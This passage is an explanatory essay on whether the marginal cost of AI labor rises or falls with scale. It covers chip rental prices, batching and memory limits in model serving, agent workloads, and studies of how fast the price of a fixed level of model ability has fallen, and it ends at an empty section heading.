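# Whether the marginal cost of AI labor rises or falls with scale

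## What the marginal cost of AI labor is and how to measure it

AI labor is work that AI systems do and that someone would otherwise pay a person to do, such as answering a customer's complaint, writing software or checking an invoice against a contract. Its marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of that work. Whether this cost rises or falls as people buy more affects wages, because an employer who can get a finished task from a machine for $40 has little reason to pay a person much more than that for it. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, according to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI. But the rent on the chips that run the models rose in 2026. Both trends are consistent with a marginal cost that falls from year to year but rises with quantity on any given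 day.

Most of this work runs on large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and commands to other software. A developer first trains the model by running vast amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the output is useful. Running the finished model to do work is called inference. The model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text of about three quarters of a word, and sellers usually charge by the token. It writes one token at a time, and each requires a new round of calculation, so a long answer costs more than a short one. An AI agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It rereads its earlier material at every step, so it can process far more tokens than its final output contains.

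The calculation happens on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Thousands of these chips are housed together in data centers, which are buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. A firm without its own chips can rent them by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour.

### The economic terms

Once a bakery has paid its rent and heated its oven, the marginal cost of another loaf is little more than the price of the flour. The average cost also includes each loaf's share of the rent and the oven, so it falls as sales grow even if the marginal cost stays the same. Training a model is a fixed cost, like buying the oven. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models how firms divide tasks between people and machines. In its model, the training cost per use falls as uses multiply, but each use still has an operating cost.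 A developer with ten times the customers can therefore report a much lower average cost even if the next task costs as much as before.

Economists call the period in which capacity is fixed the short run, and the period in which it can grow the long run. A bakery with one oven has to pay overtime to bake extra loaves this Christmas, but it can have a second oven by the next. For AI, the short run lasts until new chips, power and buildings arrive.

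A supply curve shows how the price of something changes with the quantity demanded at a given moment. When a festival fills a small town, for example, the last free hotel rooms go for several times the usual rate. Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. If room rates rise by 10 percent and only 1 percent more rooms become available, the elasticity is 0.1. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's effect on electricity markets, applies the same measure to power stations. Where generators can easily expand output, new demand from AI barely raises the price of electricity.

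A supply curve relates cost to the quantity people want now, whereas a learning curve shows unit cost falling as total past production grows. Someone who assembles flat-pack wardrobes for a living may need three hours for the first and one for the fiftieth. The saving comes from having built the previous forty-nine, so it remains even on a day with no orders.

### The cost of one accepted task

Tokens and chip-hours are inputs. What a buyer wants is an accepted task, a piece of work good enough for the person who ordered it to use. Its cost is

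C = [T(1 + m) r / (3600 v u) + H W] / p

| Letter | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| T | tokens per attempt | 2 million |
| m | extra share of tokens that goes on coordination among agents | 0.5 |
| r | cost of a chip-hour | $6 |
| v | tokens per second from one chip at full load | 1,000 |
| u | share of time the chip is busy | 0.6 |
| H | hours of human checking per attempt | 0.25 |
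| W | the checker's hourly wage | $80 |
| p | share of attempts that the buyer accepts | 0.7 |

The values are illustrative. One attempt uses 3 million tokens, including coordination. A chip with a capacity of 1,000 tokens a second that is busy 60 percent of the time produces 2.16 million tokens an hour, so the attempt takes about 1.39 chip-hours, or $8.33. Fifteen minutes of checking adds $20, bringing the cost of each attempt to $28.33. Because only 70 percent of attempts pass, an accepted task costs about $40. Doubling the chip rent would raise the cost per accepted task by about 29 percent, to $52, while doubling the checker's wage would raise it by 71 percent.

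The computing term divides a chip's hourly rent by the tokens it actually delivers in an hour, as Patil (2026) does to price a rented chip in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*. Patil defines u as the tokens delivered as a share of the tokens the chip could deliver at full load, which is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "busy". The usual monitoring software can show a chip as almost fully occupied when it is serving a single request, but in one of Patil's tests such a chip was working at about 4 percent of its capacity.

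A chip's v also depends on how fast it serves each user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, reports from a chip research firm that runs a public benchmark, describe a setup in which raising the speed each user sees from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. With those outputs, the accepted task in the example costs $31 at the slower speed, where more users share the chip, and $88 at the faster one.

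T is the crudest of the eight quantities, because a single T and a single v average over tokens that differ greatly in cost. In the recorded coding sessions that SemiAnalysis is turning into a new test, the median request has 140,000 input tokens, so 2 million tokens amount to about fourteen such requests. Nearly all of that input repeats what the model has already read, and a serving system that has kept its earlier work in memory can skip most of the calculation. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) points out more generally that the cost of a token depends on the length of the text, the other requests sharing the chip, what is still in memory, and the hardware.

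The division by p comes from *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which defines the cost of a correct answer as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the expected number needed for a first success is 1/p, here 1.43. Independence is a strong assumption. If half of the tasks succeed 90 percent of the time and half succeed 50 percent of the time, the average is still 0.7, but the expected number of attempts rises to 1.56 (the average of 1.11 and 2) and the cost rises to $44. If instead the system always fails at three tasks in ten, retries will never finish them, and their cost by this route is infinite. Someone also has to check whether each attempt succeeded. *Cost-of-Pass* marks answers against benchmarks with known solutions, which costs almost nothing. An office has no known solutions to check against, so the checking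 term sits inside the brackets and the buyer pays for checking failed attempts as well.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use the same two parts in a model of the labor market. In their model, the cost of an acceptable result is the cost of computing, including retries, plus the time people spend reviewing and correcting it, valued at the going wage. A firm gives the task to AI when this total is no greater than the wage bill for doing it by hand. Neither this total nor the formula above includes the damage a wrong result may do after someone accepts it. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds a term for this expected liability and puts it orders of magnitude above the computing cost for acts like signing contracts or settling payments.

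### From a unit cost to a cost curve

C is a marginal cost only if every variable is set to its value for the next task. Those values can move in different directions with scale. More requests raise u on a half-idle chip. More buyers can raise r when chips are scarce, more agents on one job can raise m, and a shortage of qualified checkers would raise W.

For r, Esposito and Zhang assume a supply curve with constant elasticity, X = κp^η, where X is the quantity of computing, p its price (not the acceptance rate above), κ the scale of the infrastructure and η the elasticity. They set η to 1 and try 0.25 and 4 as alternatives. These values are assumptions, not estimates, but they show how much the result depends on η. The table applies each value to the $40 task if total use of chip-hours doubles and nothing else changes.

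| Supply elasticity | Chip-hour, from $6 to | Accepted task, from $40 to | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $7.14 | $43 | 6% |
| 1 | $12 | $52 | 29% |
| 0.25 | $96 | $219 | 441% |

Buyers would drop out long before a chip-hour reached $96, so use would not double under the last row's assumptions. Marginal cost can also be well above average cost on this curve. With an elasticity of 1, the average chip-hour costs half as much to provide as the last one, and the owners of cheaper capacity keep the difference. A buyer large enough to move the market faces a higher marginal cost than the table suggests, because ordering more raises the price of every chip-hour it buys at the current market rate.

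### Why a price series cannot settle the matter

Plotting the price of AI work against the amount people use doesn't show whether scale raises or lowers marginal cost, because use has grown while the technology has improved. In a hypothetical example, buyers pay $10 for a unit of AI work in the first year. By the second year, better chips and models have cut the cost by 80 percent at every quantity, so the unit price at the old quantity would be $2. Buyers triple their purchases, which, with a supply elasticity of 1, triples the price to $6. The chart would show use tripling and the price falling 40 percent, as if scale had made AI cheaper. But the supply curve sloped upward in both years. The price fell because better technology lowered it by more than the extra purchases raised it.

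Learning curves make the effect of scale harder to measure because greater output does cut costs, but only later. Under Wright's law, the standard learning curve, unit cost is proportional to Q^(−b), where Q is total past output and b measures the strength of learning. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls at a steady rate over time, regardless of output. If past output grows exponentially, as e^(gt), where t is time and g is the growth rate, Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−bgt). This is also a steady decline over time, so no statistical method can tell the two laws apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that past output usually follows a fairly smooth exponential trend, so the two laws give similar forecasts. The economist William Nordhaus showed in 2014 that this is a fundamental problem for attempts to separate learning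 from outside technical change, as *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) recounts.

If use itself lowers the cost of AI labor, heavy buying today makes it cheaper later, whereas if the cost falls over time regardless of use, a patient buyer loses nothing by waiting.

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) examines American military production in the Second World War, when military needs largely set demand and output was only weakly correlated with time. This makes it easier to separate the effect of production experience from that of outside technical progress. Both lowered costs, in roughly similar proportions. The result is decent evidence that learning lowers costs in manufacturing, but it doesn't show what share of any fall in AI costs comes from learning, because AI output has risen together with time from the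 start.

### Price and cost

A seller's price can differ from its cost. The difference matters little today to a firm buying tokens, which pays only the price, but it affects whether that price can last. *Don't get used to cheap AI* (Axios, March 2026) reported, using figures from the data firm PitchBook, that AI labs' margins were still negative and that the margin of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been −94 percent in 2024. At that margin, a company spends $1.94 for each dollar it takes in, so a low price reflects investors' willingness to fund losses as well as efficient chips.

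The gap between price and cost can also run the other way, and it can change while prices stay the same. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times a quarter earlier, according to Sacra, a research firm that summarizes the company's accounts. That spending therefore rose from about 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of costlier short-term computing. The ratio includes spending on more than serving customers, so it is not a profit margin on tokens, but it does show that a seller's costs can change in ways its token prices would not reveal.

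The same caution applies to research on cost. Erol and colleagues count tokens and multiply by the provider's price, so their results reflect what buyers pay. Even r is both a cost to the company that runs the model and a price to the chip's owner.

### Observations that separate scale from time

One way to isolate the effect of load is to vary it while keeping the technology fixed. Patil rented Nvidia H100 chips and sent them requests at seven rates. On a single chip rented at $6.98 an hour and running a small open model, a million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request per second, $0.79 at ten per second and $0.31 at full load. The chips, models and rent did not change during the 42 runs, which took about four and a half hours of chip time in total, so load alone explains the 24-fold difference.

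However, that figure is an average cost. The rent is due whether or not the chip is in use, so one more request on a half-empty chip adds almost nothing to the bill. On a full chip, one more request makes everyone wait longer or requires a second chip. A load test also can't measure how the rent r responds to demand, because the tester takes r as given.

For r, the useful comparison is between contracts from the same period, because technological progress cannot explain a difference between two prices from the same week. In the weekly data for November 2, 2026, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) lists a median of $9.32 an hour for Nvidia's recent B300 chip on demand, meaning without a commitment, and $5.02 for a reservation. For the older H100, the medians were $3.92 and $3.26. On-demand access cost 86 percent more than a reservation for the new chip and 20 percent more for the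 old one. Part of any such premium pays the owner for the risk of idle hours and would exist even if chips were plentiful, so the difference between the two premiums is more informative than either premium alone. That difference is still rough, because the on-demand and reserved medians come from different sets of providers and the reservations mix contracts of different lengths.

Posted prices can also lag demand. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), chip owners tend to hold their on-demand prices fixed for long stretches while occupancy changes, and most rentals run for six months or more at privately negotiated rates. SemiAnalysis therefore treats the one-year contract as the most sensitive sign of tightening, since it reflects marginal demand from smaller customers and overflow from large ones. Just after demand jumps, the posted on-demand price may not have moved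 yet, in which case the gap between it and the reserved price will understate how scarce chips have become.

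## Serving more requests from the same chips

In Patil's load test, tokens from a nearly idle chip cost 24 times as much as tokens from a full one, because the full chip does most of the work once for many users. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, sit in the chip's memory, and the chip has to read them again for each new token. For a single user, this reading takes far longer than the arithmetic that follows. But the chip can use each weight it reads for many users' next tokens before fetching another. Engineers call this batching, and the batch size is the number of requests that share each reading.

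Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per step for a model on one chip, when the texts are short, as

t = max(sN / B, 2Nb / F)

N is the number of weights, s the bytes per weight, B the bytes the chip can read per second, b the batch size and F the arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time to read the weights. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each user. The chip does both at once, so t is the longer of the two times. Each token takes t/b of chip time.

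A model with 100 billion weights of half a byte each takes up 50 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip reads 8 terabytes a second and performs 9,000 trillion operations a second at this precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The chip therefore takes 6.25 milliseconds to read the weights once, but only 0.022 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. The table uses the illustrative rent of $6 per chip-hour.

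| Batch size | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second from the chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 ms | 160 | 160 | $10.42 |
| 32 | 6.25 ms | 160 | 5,120 | $0.33 |
| 256 | 6.25 ms | 160 | 40,960 | $0.041 |
| 512 | 11.4 ms | 88 | 45,000 | $0.037 |

Up to a batch of 256, extra users cost nothing and nobody waits longer. Reading the model's weights from memory and doing the arithmetic take equal time at a batch of sF/2B, here 281, where s is bytes per parameter, F is arithmetic operations per second, and B is memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Above that size, arithmetic is the limit, and a bigger batch slows every user without saving chip time. Erdil concludes that an operator should then send the surplus requests to another copy of the model.

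Many of the largest open models can use much bigger batches. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion for any one token. For a large batch, the chips still have to read nearly all of the blocks, but they do little arithmetic per token. With the B200's figures, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 9,200 requests. An operator with thousands of simultaneous users spread over many chips could in principle benefit from batches that large, but in practice other limits are reached first.

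### Memory for each user's context

The formula above leaves out the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far in each request, because recalculating them for every new token would be very slow. The cache grows with the length of the text, and in Erdil's fuller model the chip reads it at every step along with the weights. Users share the weights, but the cache holds separate data for each conversation.

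Suppose the cache takes 160 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure for a conventional design. The B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, of which the example model leaves 130 for caches. If each request has 1,000 tokens of text, about 800 requests fit. If each has 140,000, the median input in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions, only five fit. At that length, a million tokens cost $15.08 when the chip serves one user and $6.75 when it serves five. Even with unlimited memory, the cost could not fall below $4.67, the cost of reading each user's own cache.

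Developers have therefore worked to shrink the cache. DeepSeek's V3 model stores a compressed version, which requires about four times as much arithmetic in the part of the model that uses the cache.

Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured how the gain from sharing chips shrinks. They ran 2,993 medical requests through a model with 30 billion weights on two of Nvidia's older A800 chips, priced at $1.58 an hour for the pair. Raising the number of requests in progress from 8 to 48 cut the total time from 2,034 to 774 seconds and the cost from $0.89 to $0.34. They call this diminishing marginal cost, but each figure is an average over the whole test. The model also wrote 17 percent more text when it handled 8 requests at a time, which exaggerates the saving. The table corrects for this by dividing their costs by the number of output tokens.

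| Requests in progress | Output tokens per second, both chips | Tokens per second for each request | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 458 | 57 | $0.96 |
| 16 | 694 | 43 | $0.63 |
| 32 | 895 | 28 | $0.49 |
| 48 | 1,029 | 21 | $0.43 |
| 64 | 1,192 | 19 | $0.37 |
| 128 | 1,218 | 10 | $0.36 |

Zhuang and colleagues recommend serving 48 requests at once and report that throughput drops sharply beyond that. This refers to the speed of each request, which falls below their minimum of 20 tokens a second. Total output still rises at 64 requests and is almost flat from there to 128. A hospital could therefore use the cheaper settings to summarize records overnight, but not when doctors are waiting for answers.

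### The price of a faster reply

Large models have to run on several chips, which must exchange results several times in each layer of the model. Splitting the work across more chips reduces the time spent reading memory and doing arithmetic but increases the time spent waiting for messages. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, puts the minimum delay for one such exchange at 30 microseconds on a standard eight-chip server, even for a single byte. Beyond some number of chips, adding more makes replies slower. In a simplified version of Erdil's mathematical model, Llama 3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights, reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100 chips.

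Erdil searches over batch sizes and numbers of chips to find the lowest cost at each speed. If the links between chips could carry unlimited data, the fastest service would cost only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Real links are limited, and the data they carry grows with the batch, so a fast service needs small batches and loses much of the saving from reading the model's weights once for many requests. Speculative decoding eases this trade-off by using a faster method to guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one step. Epoch AI says this can double the speed at the same cost.

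Serving each user faster can sharply reduce a chip's total output. In the July 2026 figures in SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a B200 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro produces 255 output tokens a second when each user receives 75 tokens a second, but only 117 when each user receives 100. This one-third increase in speed therefore more than doubles the cost per token. On the newer B300, the same increase cuts output from 247 to 193 tokens a second, so the cost per token rises by only 28 percent.

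Limits on waiting time also keep operators from running at the cheapest load. Patil's lowest cost per token came at a load where the slowest 1 percent of requests waited more than seven seconds for their first token. When Patil required 99 percent of requests to start within 0.3 seconds and continue at no more than 0.05 seconds per token, the lowest achievable cost rose by 13 to 91 percent across six combinations of model and precision.

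### Agents and reused context

Agents now account for much of the traffic. According to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source serving program, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was producing 64 percent of enterprise customers' combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT by June 2026.

Memory matters more for agent work than for short questions. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) used 393 recorded coding sessions to build a new workload for InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark. The test replays these sessions with artificial text but keeps the original lengths, pauses and bursts of helper agents. Testers raise the load by running more sessions at once. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

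Most of that input repeats earlier turns, so the cost depends on whether the cache is still in memory when the agent returns. On an eight-chip B300 server with 384 live sessions, the chips' fast memory supplied 91 percent of the input. On a B200 server, which has a third less of this memory, it supplied 73 percent even with only 196 sessions, and almost 20 percent came from slower ordinary memory. A server that can use neither has to process the text again. In one test, a software change that let vLLM fetch old caches from ordinary memory instead of recalculating them raised output by 82 percent.

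Adding sessions to a server can therefore become more expensive once its fast memory is full. The next session pushes out context that other sessions will need, so its marginal cost includes the extra work the server must then do for them. Quilici and colleagues found that the older H200, which has less memory, could compete on cost at low loads but became unreasonably slow as the number of users grew.

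In some models, each new input token also takes more computation as the prompt gets longer. In the traditional design, the model compares each token with every token before it, so the total work grows with the square of the length. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested whether commercial models still behave this way. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, in shuffled order and with reasoning turned off, and measured how long the first token of each reply took to arrive. Only about 2,000 tokens of each prompt came from a cache. The table shows how much 10,000 more tokens add to the wait, estimated from fitted curves.

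| Model | At 100,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71 ms | 216 ms | 3.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 136 ms | 324 ms | 2.4 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 129 ms | 129 ms | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | 218 ms | 218 ms | none |

The constant figures for the Claude models come from straight-line fits. Sonnet's data support a straight line well, but Opus's are too noisy to rule out a curve. Waiting time includes network delays and queues, so it is only a rough guide to computing cost. Still, the rise in the OpenAI models was clear under three treatments of the noise. OpenAI also charges double for input when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Later tests by Epoch AI suggest developers can reduce the rise. The curved part of the fit was 59 percent smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol.

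Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can serve, because memory and communication matter so much for agents. Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares chips on all three. Combined with chip sales, the index implies that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so capacity for agents per unit of arithmetic rose about 1.8-fold. This gain reflects better hardware over time rather than greater scale.

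### What large operators gain

An operator with more customers can keep its chips busier. Suppose requests arrive independently and a server has 25 in progress on average. The number typically varies by its square root, 5, so an operator that wants room for two such swings needs capacity for 35 requests and uses 71 percent of it on average. With an average of 2,500, the swing is 50, so the operator needs capacity for 2,600 and uses 96 percent of it, which makes the cost per token about a quarter lower. Real customers are less independent, since many work the same hours. Providers can fill the quiet hours with non-urgent work, which Patil notes they sell at about half price.

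Scale helps less directly with caching, because an agent mostly reuses its own earlier context, which a single server can hold. SemiAnalysis warns in *About InferenceX* that reuse collapses unless an operator with many servers sends each conversation back to the chips that hold its cache. In one AgentX setup running the MiniMax M3 model, each group of chips had a quarter of the cache to itself. With 32 live sessions, the system found only 29 percent of its input in the cache, although 96 percent was possible.

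Good cache management saves a lot of money at either scale. Epoch AI prices a request to Claude Opus 5 with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens at about 8 cents. If the cache had expired and the provider had to store all the input again, the same request would cost about 66 cents at Anthropic's listed prices.

Specialized clusters favor large operators more clearly. Reading a prompt takes mostly arithmetic, while writing the reply takes mostly memory traffic, so operators can give each stage its own chips. This is worthwhile only with enough requests to keep both groups of chips busy. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and hardware, allows this arrangement in its agent benchmark. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports the first results, with 61,354 agents per megawatt on a rack of 72 linked GB300 chips and 21,053 on a single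 server with B300 chips of the same generation.

That threefold advantage is per unit of power, and a rack also costs more to own. On MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers produced more per dollar than the racks, partly because the racks' software was immature. Linking more chips seems to be worth the extra cost mainly for models too large for one server, such as Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights do not fit on an eight-chip B200 machine.

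Large operators can also spread engineering costs over more tokens. OpenAI says it continuously measures live traffic, finds waste and changes its serving software, and that its own models speed up this work. Smaller operators get some similar improvements free. AgentX led to more than 70 proposed changes to open-source serving programs and related tools. One of these raised output by 27 percent by stopping a program from preparing new code for each length of text.

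For a small model, one busy chip captures most of the savings. Patil's single H100 came within about 20 percent of its lowest cost at 25 requests a second. That is 2.2 million short requests a day, so a firm must be fairly large, or its demand very steady, to match a big provider by running the model itself. At one request a second, Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, cost $15.25 per million output tokens on two rented chips, slightly more than the $15 list price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model. A small firm can instead buy tokens from a provider that pools requests from many customers. Using 2024 prices for two Llama 3 models, Erdil estimated that providers charged less than twice their chip rental costs, so competition was already passing on much of the benefit of scale.

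A provider needs far more traffic to fill the hardware for a large model. The GB300 result works out to 57.5 agents per chip, or about 4,100 on a 72-chip rack. Another agent adds little to the cost until the rack is full. Marginal cost then rises until the operator adds a second rack, which costs about as much as the first and serves about as many agents. At a constant chip rent, the long-run cost per agent therefore falls steeply up to a few thousand simultaneous agents and is roughly flat beyond that. A provider with millions of users is already past that point, so its cost per token depends mostly on what it pays for the next chip.

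## The falling price of a fixed level of ability

Fuller batches and better serving software make each token cheaper, but a buyer can also save by switching to a newer model that does the same work with less computation. Researchers measure this saving with the fixed-ability price, which is the lowest price, on a given date, among models that reach a chosen score on a test.

In 2025, Epoch AI calculated how the price of reaching a given score had fallen, for a range of scores on six benchmarks. One benchmark, GPQA Diamond, consists of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33 percent on it in March 2023, and the table lists the later models that scored at least as high at a new lowest price.

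| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, but very unevenly. It dropped 12-fold in one week in early 2024 and hardly moved after May. The first and last prices alone imply a 27-fold fall per year, while Epoch AI's fitted trend line gives 40-fold.

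Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The slowest decline was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which went from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which went from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, based on only four models. That 62-fold drop becomes roughly 900-fold a year only if the same pace continues for another five months, and Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would persist.

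### Later estimates

A price per token misses any change in the number of tokens a model needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore prices whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Its main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition math problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing faults in real software, it fell 4.7-fold a year, halving about every five months. However, the coding estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90 percent interval ranges from a price increase of almost 50 percent to a 32-fold decrease.

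The most recent update, Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), summarizes a longer Epoch AI report. It found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year on math and 7- to 10-fold on games. In the paper's main example, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents. That is a 725-fold fall, compared with about 45-fold at the average rate.

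Studies of the whole market find much slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the price of a million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or just under fourfold a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far more capable than GPT-3, so the price of GPT-3's level of ability fell further.

Du then sorts models into three bands by price and estimates how long prices in each took to halve: 1.10 years below $0.50 per million input tokens, 1.55 years from $0.50 to $5, and 3.59 years above $5. Prices in the top band barely follow a trend. These halving times are weak evidence of how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls, because a model that gets cheap enough drops into the band below. Du's example of the middle band starts with GPT-4 at $30, a price that belongs in the top band.

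*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the price of a fixed level of ability with a hedonic index, which estimates how price varies with quality. The index combines 21,024 list prices with an ability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of ability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Prices of models already on sale fell only 7 percent a year, so most of the decline came from new models.

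*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar index but gives more weight to models that customers use more. It finds that prices fell by about 70 percent a year from February 2024 to October 2026.

| Source | What it prices | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 |
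| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test run at a given score | 5 to 12 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Tokens at constant quality, weighted by use | 3.3 |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant ability, all models counted | 1.7 |
| Du | Tokens within a price band | 1.2 to 1.9 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether a study follows the cheapest model or the typical one. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, their estimate of the yearly fall in price for GPQA Diamond dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. For all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it was 1.2-fold, with an interval that includes no fall. They suggest that developers often aim for qualities a single test doesn't measure, such as speed.

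The rate of decline also depends on the age of the ability. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first seller can briefly charge a premium. A study that starts when a score is first reached will therefore find a much faster decline than one that tracks an old score. The 900-fold figure comes from such an early period.

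Zhu's data suggest that the period also matters. Even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability fell by only 37 to 57 percent a year, depending on the level, and the main index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Seven months is too short to establish a new trend, since the interval for the change runs from a 17 percent fall to a 32 percent rise.

Measuring price per token instead of per answer can make a fall in price look like a rise. To get about 27 percent of the problems right on FrontierMath, a very difficult math test, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5.2 cost about a third as much overall, which means each of its tokens cost almost three times as much.

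Which rate applies depends on how the buyer behaves. A firm that has one unchanging job, tests every new model and always switches to the cheapest can come close to the fast rates, while a firm that stays with the same model saves almost nothing on list price. Actual customers are in between. The average price they paid per token fell 17 percent a year while the quality-adjusted price fell 70 percent, so they took most of the gain as better models rather than lower prices.

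### Where the savings come from

Developers have learned to get the same ability from much smaller models. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate good worked solutions written by a large one. Better training data and methods have the same effect. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 44 percent on MMLU and cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. By September 2024, Llama 3.2 3B, with about 3 billion weights, scored 64 percent and cost $0.08 per million tokens. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the arithmetic further by using only some of a model's weights for each token. Du cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, an 18-fold reduction.

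Newer models also reach an answer in fewer tokens, as the FrontierMath comparison shows. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning considerably shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Lower numerical precision means storing each weight with fewer digits. The B200 chip in the previous section's example needs 12.5 milliseconds to read 100 billion weights of one byte each, but 6.25 milliseconds if each weight takes half a byte. When the time spent reading weights limits speed, this halves the computing cost of a token, provided the answers remain good enough.

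Competition lowers prices without reducing the cost of doing the work. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4's ability from $30 to $5 per million input tokens and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. The date is plausible, but Du tested every candidate date and kept the one with the strongest result, which makes the evidence for a break look stronger than it is. In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model undercut OpenAI's o1 by 96 percent. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, though R1 was a different model and may have cost less to run.

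Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these causes. Because anyone can sell access to an open-weight model, competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore assume that changes in profit margins don't affect the price trend for open models. They then remove the effect of better chips, which they take to cut the cost of a given amount of computing by 30 percent a year, and attribute the rest to algorithms, a broad category that includes distillation, training data and model design. The table applies their method to their estimates; the first row is the product of the last three.

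| Annual fall | Science questions | Competition math |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The agreement between the two algorithm figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because their 90 percent intervals are wide, running from about 1.5 to 7 and from 1.4 to 8. Still, Du also finds that software and model design matter far more than chips. The distinction between shrinking margins and better algorithms affects forecasts because competition can lower prices only until the margin is gone, while better algorithms can keep lowering the cost.

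### Whether tests flatter small models

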